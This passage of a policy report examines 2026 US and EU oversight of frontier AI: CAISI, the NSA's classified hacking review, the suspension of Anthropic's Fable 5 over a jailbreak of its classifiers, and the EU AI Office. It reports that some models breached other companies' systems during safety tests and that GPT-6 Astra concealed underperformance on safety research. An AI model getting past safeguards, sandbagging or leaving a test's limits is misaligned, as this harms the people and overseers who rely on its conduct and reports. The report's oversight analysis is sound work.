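The instruction to focus on demonstrable risks may discourage the centre from going further, but loss of control has already occurred, in the attack on Hugging Face in July. The centre has since issued guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. This could help a company contain an escape, but it does not help the government identify which models are likely to attempt one.

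### Two directors and an order to stop publishing

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct the centre, but Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days. Mitchell's article at first said that Burns would leave the centre altogether, but a correction withdrew this. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The dispute may have counted against Burns, but there is no public proof that it did.

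Chris Fall took over and announced the new agreements in May, then resigned on July 20 after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also took charge of the centre. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

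Between these two departures, the centre lost much of its freedom to publish. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified testing of models' hacking skills. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. His White House office later asked companies to withhold models from AISI. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

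There are reasons to keep some hacking tests secret, but a general pause would also hide harmless results. Even some administration officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, sent a letter of objection on June 26 to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. He asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). His main argument was about competition with China. He wrote that published tests help American researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with the centre.

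### What stopped and what continued

The centre has continued to publish some research since the news of the pause, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre had stopped. On July 17, five weeks after that news, the centre released a 21-page report on another Chinese open-weight model, *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On September 17 it published an assessment of the successor, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, cites that assessment. NIST's list also includes joint work with AISI, the guidance on incidents, and a draft on how to measure how much AI helps its users, which is open for comment until February 2027.

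The GLM-5.2 assessment tested the model's safeguards as well as its ability. The model refused most of the 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten longer tasks where it had to build a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) and the purpose was not openly malicious. The report warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards anyway.

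It even published hacking scores for American models, so the pause did not make all such figures secret. In a test of building exploits, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57% of the possible goals with its outer safeguards switched off, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

Both full assessments after June were of Chinese open-weight models. Separate public reporting on American companies' models seems to have stopped, though there was little of it before. The clearest examples are the joint tests with AISI in 2024. The public can therefore read the government's detailed assessments of Chinese models but seldom its assessments of the models most Americans use. It is unclear whether Budd's letter helped. The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks after the letter, but officials may never have meant the pause to cover Chinese models.

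### Budget and staff

Several figures for the centre's budget are in circulation, and they measure different things. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP, the Institute for Progress, counts $15 million, because the centre also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. A figure of $55 million also appears, which is probably the allocation for AI research across the whole of NIST. The annual amounts compare as follows:

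| Amount | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress for 2026 | FedScoop |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the two-year loan | IFP |
| $20 million | Proposed in a House bill, H.R. 9363 | FedScoop |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 | IFP |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of everything the administration has asked the centre to do | IFP |
| $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of the real need | FedScoop |

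The Associated Press puts the centre's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million a year. Obernolte's figure would therefore give the American centre a somewhat larger budget than the British one, but a far smaller share of its government's total spending. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share.

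IFP assumes a technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said it was hard to hire people who could earn much more in industry, and suggested they work for the government for limited periods. That would bring in current knowledge, but with the same risk of industry ties as at AISI.

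Obernolte, a California Republican, chose $100 million without a detailed costing. He proposed the figure as an amendment to his own bill, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. IFP's $84 million is the sum of the staff and computing costs for each task. It includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to run tests and follow developments in AI. A serious programme of alignment testing could well cost more.

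The government could find some of this money without waiting for Congress. NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. Raman, who runs both NIST and the centre, is well placed to move funds, but the money would come from other NIST laboratories.

### Closer to the White House

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement leaves few written records, so outsiders would struggle to tell who had changed or delayed a report.

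Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. Others think the link to the White House could bring more attention and perhaps more money to the centre, which is easy to ignore as a small office deep in the Commerce Department.

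So far, there is more evidence for the first reading. White House officials restricted the centre's publications in June, before anyone reported the new arrangement. The extra money has not arrived, although the president's request for 2027 and Kratsios's testimony show some willingness to provide it. If the centre published a finding that embarrassed a large American company, that would be a good sign for its independence.

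On October 4 Trump also announced a separate body to coordinate AI policy, called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

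The Force has much better access to the president than the centre, and its members run agencies with real powers. But its announced task is to coordinate policy and keep America in the lead, and none of the four officials named comes from the Commerce Department. The announcement did not give the centre a seat on the Force or require the Force to consider the centre's test results. The gap between expertise and authority could therefore remain.

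### Bills to put the centre into law

Officials have changed the centre's name and mission easily, which is one argument for giving it a basis in law. Several members of Congress proposed doing so in 2026. Obernolte's H.R. 9363 made the most visible progress when the House science committee approved it unanimously in June.

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the Senate version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, in February. It would require NIST to have such a centre, whose mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary good practice. The centre would assess AI systems using information that is public or that companies choose to provide.

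Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) deals more directly with political pressure. It would bind the centre to federal rules on scientific integrity and let staff and outsiders report violations confidentially and anonymously. An employee could, for example, report a superior who had rewritten a finding. But the director of NIST, or someone the director chose, would still run the centre. The section on the centre would authorise only $10 million for 2027 and expire after six years.

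Lieu's bill would also keep the centre voluntary, with no new enforcement power and no requirement that companies share data with it. No federal, state or local agency could use what a company had shared with the centre to regulate that company. This might encourage companies to be frank, but if a company's confidential data showed the centre that a model was dangerous, a regulator would have to find its own evidence before acting. Other bills before Congress would create a regulator with power to block a model.

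## The NSA's classified review and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave the leading role in testing frontier models to the NSA rather than the Commerce Department's centre. Ten days later, before the NSA's new system existed, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a reported jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

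### What the executive order set up

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to build a testing system. The lead agencies were the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not publicly define.

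The NSA's director makes the final decision on the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the defence department. The Commerce Department advises on the system's design through NIST, but is not listed among those the director consults about the threshold.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model in development is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before public release as some accounts say, so the public may wait considerably longer. The administration reportedly cut the period from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US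 government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it should be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The provision applies only to that section. Elsewhere, the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the administration soon used one of those powers.

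The order does not mention alignment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. A model that deceived its operators but hacked poorly would fall below the NSA's threshold. Even for models that hack well, the benchmark covers only part of the danger. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that by early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Those incidents depended on both the models' skill and their failure to stay within the limits of a test.

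The order does not explain how to judge a company's safeguards either. That was the question officials faced ten days later.

### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws. It released Fable 5 to the public with protections that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

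Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a similar source said only that the government had not objected. No formal approval procedure existed yet, so the two sources may be describing the same conversations.

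Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also stressed his concern about the hacking skills of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

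On Friday, June 12, about six senior officials, including Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross, joined three calls with Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, according to Politico's reconstruction, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Bessent told him this was a "bad decision". PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reported that Trump agreed to restrictions.

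Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

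The two sides describe that day very differently. The accounts below come from Anthropic's statement, Axios, Herrera and Nolan, Digital Today, and *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

| Disputed point | Administration and its sources | Anthropic and its sources |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials spent hours trying to persuade the company | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes, without earlier notice |
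| Evidence | The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings, and officials judged them sufficient | Officials gave only spoken evidence and few details |
| Danger | The bypass opened up dangerous hacking skills | It exposed minor flaws that weaker models can also find |
| China | Suspected Chinese-linked access to Mythos was part of the reason | Officials did not raise it in the talks about the jailbreak |

### What prompted the order

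Amazon's warning explains the timing, but the administration was already worried. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that officials had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos and later learned of about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

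A source close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some news reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that the Chinese motive rests on anonymous sources. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post. A story that moved the blame away from Amazon's tip would have suited Amazon, though nothing suggests that Bezos influenced the Post's report.

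The legal form of the order fits the worry about China better than the worry about the jailbreak, because a ban on foreigners would not stop an American criminal from using the same jailbreak. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would use the models. But officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and lifted the controls after the company had dealt with it, which suggests they were responding to Amazon's report. Probably both worries mattered, and the earlier quarrel made officials less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. The company was also in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied that this had influenced the decision.

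Lawyers doubted that the government had the power it used, and the law firm Mayer Brown explained why in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had said in three published opinions that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The rule on foreign military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, but the government lifted the controls before any court ordered it to.

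### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argued that Amazon had shown very little. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described the method as essentially asking Fable to read a body of code and fix the flaws, which had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fuller account, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. That detail, which the first statement did not mention, makes the officials' alarm somewhat easier to understand.

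The company then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are correct, Fable would have given a criminal nothing that cheaper models did not already offer.

Anthropic also said it had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, including such ordinary work, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. In its view, Amazon's method had reached only this safety margin.

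Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had given her the report, but her reading matches the company's later tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

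Administration officials were more concerned about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the standard set by Mythos. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the best argument for this view. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for the public, and if people could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, they would have much the same model. The tests on weaker models do not fully answer this argument, because they show only what Amazon's researchers obtained, not what a determined attacker might obtain by developing the method.

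Testing Amazon's method on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can perform would have helped. Anthropic reported that the method exposed no skills unique to that class, but in its June 30 account it gave comparisons only for the flaws in Amazon's report. The administration had disclosed no specific threat by the time the models returned. On the public evidence, the demonstration was minor. The wider worry was reasonable, but it had existed since the launch three days earlier and hardly explains a 90-minute deadline.

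Finding a jailbreak is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because nearly every model has one, so officials need to know how bad the jailbreak is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of releases are dangerous, and that testers find a narrow jailbreak in 99% of the dangerous ones and 95% of the safe ones. Finding one then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to only 5.2%.

No agreed measure of that existed in June. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

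- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

Amazon's method would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score higher on the third, since it seems to have needed only a fairly simple request. A shared scale would have given the two sides something more definite to argue about. But a government that simply adopted the scale would be judging companies by a standard those companies wrote.

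### Who checked the evidence

The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings before the order, according to Digital Today. Amazon's report reached officials on Thursday and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday afternoon, so the agency had about a day at most for its review. The NSA has not published its reasoning. The main accounts of those two days contain no sign that officials consulted CAISI, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, or AISI, although AISI had recently tested the same safeguards.

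More specialists took part once the models were offline. Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. Commerce teams led the technical talks. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the other participants as the NSA, Cairncross, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. But daily contact resumed, and an agreement took shape over the following two weeks.

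On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. His letter, described in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), did not mention Fable. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards and it was Fable's safeguards that had caused the alarm. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who had access, because they could check a list of organisations but not millions of customers. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

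The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. Two pieces of technical evidence supported the decision. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though it also refused more harmless programming requests. CAISI had also tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic's announcement, which gives no figures from these tests, the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when the government acted.

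Lutnick's letter relied on Anthropic's promises as well as tests. DW reports that the company agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. The reversal therefore does not show whether the original judgement was wrong. Officials may have concluded that the danger was small, or obtained the repair and cooperation they wanted. Some news outlets also attributed the reversal to industry pressure and fear of falling behind foreign rivals.

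The mistake, if it was one, was fairly easy to reverse, but customers lost a product at a few hours' notice, and defenders in allied countries lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. According to Chatham House, the EU had been offered access to Mythos only days before the directive, after weeks of negotiation.

### Should a security agency be the judge?

The NSA has advantages in judging the hacking skills of AI models. It breaks into foreign computer systems and helps to protect American ones, so its staff know which capabilities would matter in an attack. It can also test a model against weaknesses that the government could not safely reveal to outsiders. Because the test questions stay secret, developers cannot train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. As a security agency with cleared staff, the NSA can also act quickly when a danger is urgent.

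Few of these advantages apply to alignment, because knowledge of foreign hackers does not help anyone determine whether a model is hiding its intentions. If officials later expanded the classified review to cover alignment, they would need different specialists and a different benchmark.

The NSA also has its own interests. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported that the agency uses Mythos for cyberattacks. Using a model may help the agency judge it. But the NSA could also benefit if it kept a powerful hacking tool while others waited for access, or if a flaw the model found stayed unrepaired. There is no public evidence that these interests have affected a review.

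The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the structure of the system. Its author, Mingyan Liu, reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider able to catch errors. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same president and may share the same assumptions. Liu proposes adding independent assessors with security clearances and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Using the assessors would take extra time and money. Publishing the criteria should have little downside, because the government can explain what kind of hospital or bank qualifies for early access without revealing how to attack one.

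The June episode supports Liu's concern, even though the new framework was not yet in force. An outside reviewer could have run Amazon's examples on GPT-5.5 before the shutdown. If the result had matched Anthropic's, officials could still have restricted Fable, but they would have had to explain why a skill already on the market was dangerous in this model.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026) proposes separating the technical judgement from the power to act on it. CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau could restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The expiry date would have made no difference in June, because the controls lasted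 only 18 days, but the written finding would have required officials to state what harm they expected, and Anthropic could have appealed.

The Atlantic Council accepts that some details of the benchmark should stay classified, but wants the government to publish the criteria that can lead to restrictions on a company. An examiner can similarly keep the questions secret and still tell candidates what the exam covers and what mark they need. Attackers might learn a little from a published threshold, such as which abilities worry the government most. That seems a small risk to take so that companies can plan and outsiders can see whether officials apply the same rule to everyone.

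*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, warns mainly about unequal treatment. In its hypothetical example, an administration secretly lets one political party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other. The paper offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the current secrecy the public might not find out if it did. The think tank still accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. When Anthropic protested on June 12, it similarly wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

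### The framework since August

Companies began to treat voluntary review as compulsory before the framework was ready. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners. It agreed to this limit two weeks after the government shut down models from its rival Anthropic. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation on the day of the limited release, argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system.

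Courts may not be able to prevent this, although lawyers had expected them to. An analysis on the website Just Security argued that judges would quickly block any compulsory permit system without a basis in law, but a court has nothing to block if a company agrees to wait. A lawsuit may also take longer than the delay it challenges.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, and people expected the framework to resemble the reviews already under way, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported. Only participating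 companies were to receive the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Smaller developers complained that this gave the largest ones an advantage, because a company that has not seen the rules cannot easily prepare for them or decide whether to take part. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasons for any result. So critics who want stronger AI rules and those who want fewer agree that the government should publish this information.

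By late August, the NSA wanted access to every AI model, but its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House framework for testing models was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It had still not been published in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments. The question about sharing already mattered in practice, as AISI's loss of early access in September had shown.

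Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well the classified review works. As with AISI, a record of its predictions and their outcomes would help. The NSA could give such a record to a congressional committee in secret, but the order does not require it to.

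## Regulators with legal powers: the EU AI Office and the bills before the US Congress

AISI and the American testing centre both need a company's consent to test an unreleased model. When the Trump administration wanted Anthropic's models withdrawn in June, it had to interpret an export law broadly. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has powers written for regulating AI. It can demand documents from the maker of a frontier model, test the model and have it taken off the European market. Members of the US Congress have made three proposals for a comparable regulator.

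### What the AI Office can demand

National authorities enforce most of the EU's AI Act, including its rules on hiring software. But the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it delegates this work to the AI Office, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. Every maker of such a model has to document it. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Makers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

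These duties extend to alignment. The Act's preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention. A code of practice from July 2025 makes loss of control one of four risks that a company must always assess. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused. The American executive order of June 2026 deals only with hacking.

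An investigation would normally start with a demand for documents and information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, these include a description of how the company trained the model. If the documents do not settle whether the company has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, it can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. AISI has no right to demand these documents or this access.

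The Commission can then require changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure: steps to comply with the Act, steps to reduce a risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition, only the general one that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". A company would probably test that wording in court. The Office may also talk to the company before the Commission requires a measure, and the Commission can make any promises the company makes in those talks legally binding.

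The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one, refuses access or supplies misleading documents. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer might prefer to pay if it expected an early launch to bring in more than that, so the Commission's power to take a model off the market is the stronger threat. But that power does little once a company has published a model's weights and other people have copies.

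Companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Act delayed the powers to enforce them by a year. *Article 90* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the panel's alerts start on August 2, 2026, and the other powers in the same chapter follow the same timetable. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant mainly to postpone rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The Commission's text of July 27, which includes the amendments, keeps the original wording for all three kinds of measure.

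A developer can launch a model in Europe without a licence from the Office, which then has to find a reason to intervene. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, which leaves the Office with little power over it.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The European Commission has recruited 60 outside experts to a scientific panel that advises the Office on how to classify and evaluate models. Under Article 68 of the Act, the Commission chooses them for their current expertise and their independence from AI developers, and also considers the balance of nationalities and genders. Members may not take instructions from anyone. Each must publish a declaration of interests, and the Office must run a system to prevent conflicts of interest.

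These rules are stricter than the British approach of hiring from AI companies and having a founder sell his shares. They also exclude the people who know most about how the newest models work. A professor's declaration of interests covers current consulting work but not hopes of joining an AI lab next year.

The panel's most important power is to send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning with reasons. According to RGPD's *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel may send one only if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter duties. The alert must name a contact at the developer and describe the relevant facts. The panel can include information gathered on its own initiative, and it can ask the Commission to demand documents from the company.

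The European Commission's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to vote for an alert, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. If 40% of specialists in the field believed a model posed such a risk, and the panel were a random sample of those specialists, it would reach 31 votes only about 4% of the time. That threshold seems too high for a step that only prompts the Office to look more closely. Recalling a model ought to require strong agreement, but an inquiry has much milder consequences, and serious worry among a large minority of experts is a good reason to start one. The panel can still pass on such worries as ordinary advice, without the formal status of an alert.

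After receiving an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, once it has informed the board of member states' representatives. *Recital 163* in the law's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes alerts more firmly, as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create a duty. Article 90 therefore gives the experts a formal way to raise concerns but does not require the Commission to investigate them.

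### Whether the Office can use its powers

The Office has had its powers for only four months, too short a time to judge it by results. The Commission's record with another technology law suggests that enforcement may be slow. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, the Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. A frontier developer would have replaced its model several times in that time. A case about a dangerous model would presumably be more urgent, but a company with good lawyers could contest every step.

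Staffing is another limit. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. Testing frontier models is also only part of the Office's work. AISI has over 100 technical staff for a narrower job. Appointing outside experts could fill some of the gap, provided they can start quickly and have no ties to the company under investigation.

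The Office is not an independent agency either, because the Act defines it as a function of the Commission, which also wants Europe to build more AI. The Commission's leaders also have to consider trade with the United States, and one of the American testing centre's stated duties is to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An official who finds a fault in an American model may therefore have to persuade superiors that it is worth a dispute with Washington. A company can challenge a decision it considers unjustified before the EU's Court of Justice, but nobody has an equally simple remedy if the Commission does too little.

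### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three American bills would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills are at different stages and could all still change a good deal.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the bill to a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier. The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan has since dropped that part. A summary of the revised bill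 came out on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, but Trahan says the two are still talking.

The July version shows how a law might define misalignment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents". It also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside a planned test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The bill text, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

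GPT-6 Astra's concealed underperformance on safety research is a useful test of this wording. The model hid something from its developer, but whether poor work "subverts controls" is debatable, and it would be even harder to show that it made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI could have argued in good faith that it had nothing to report. Regulators would want to hear about such cases early, while the evidence is ambiguous, so it would make sense to set a lower threshold for reporting than for blocking a model.

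Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer wrote it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

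| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | The company, then the AI Office or experts it appoints | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators |
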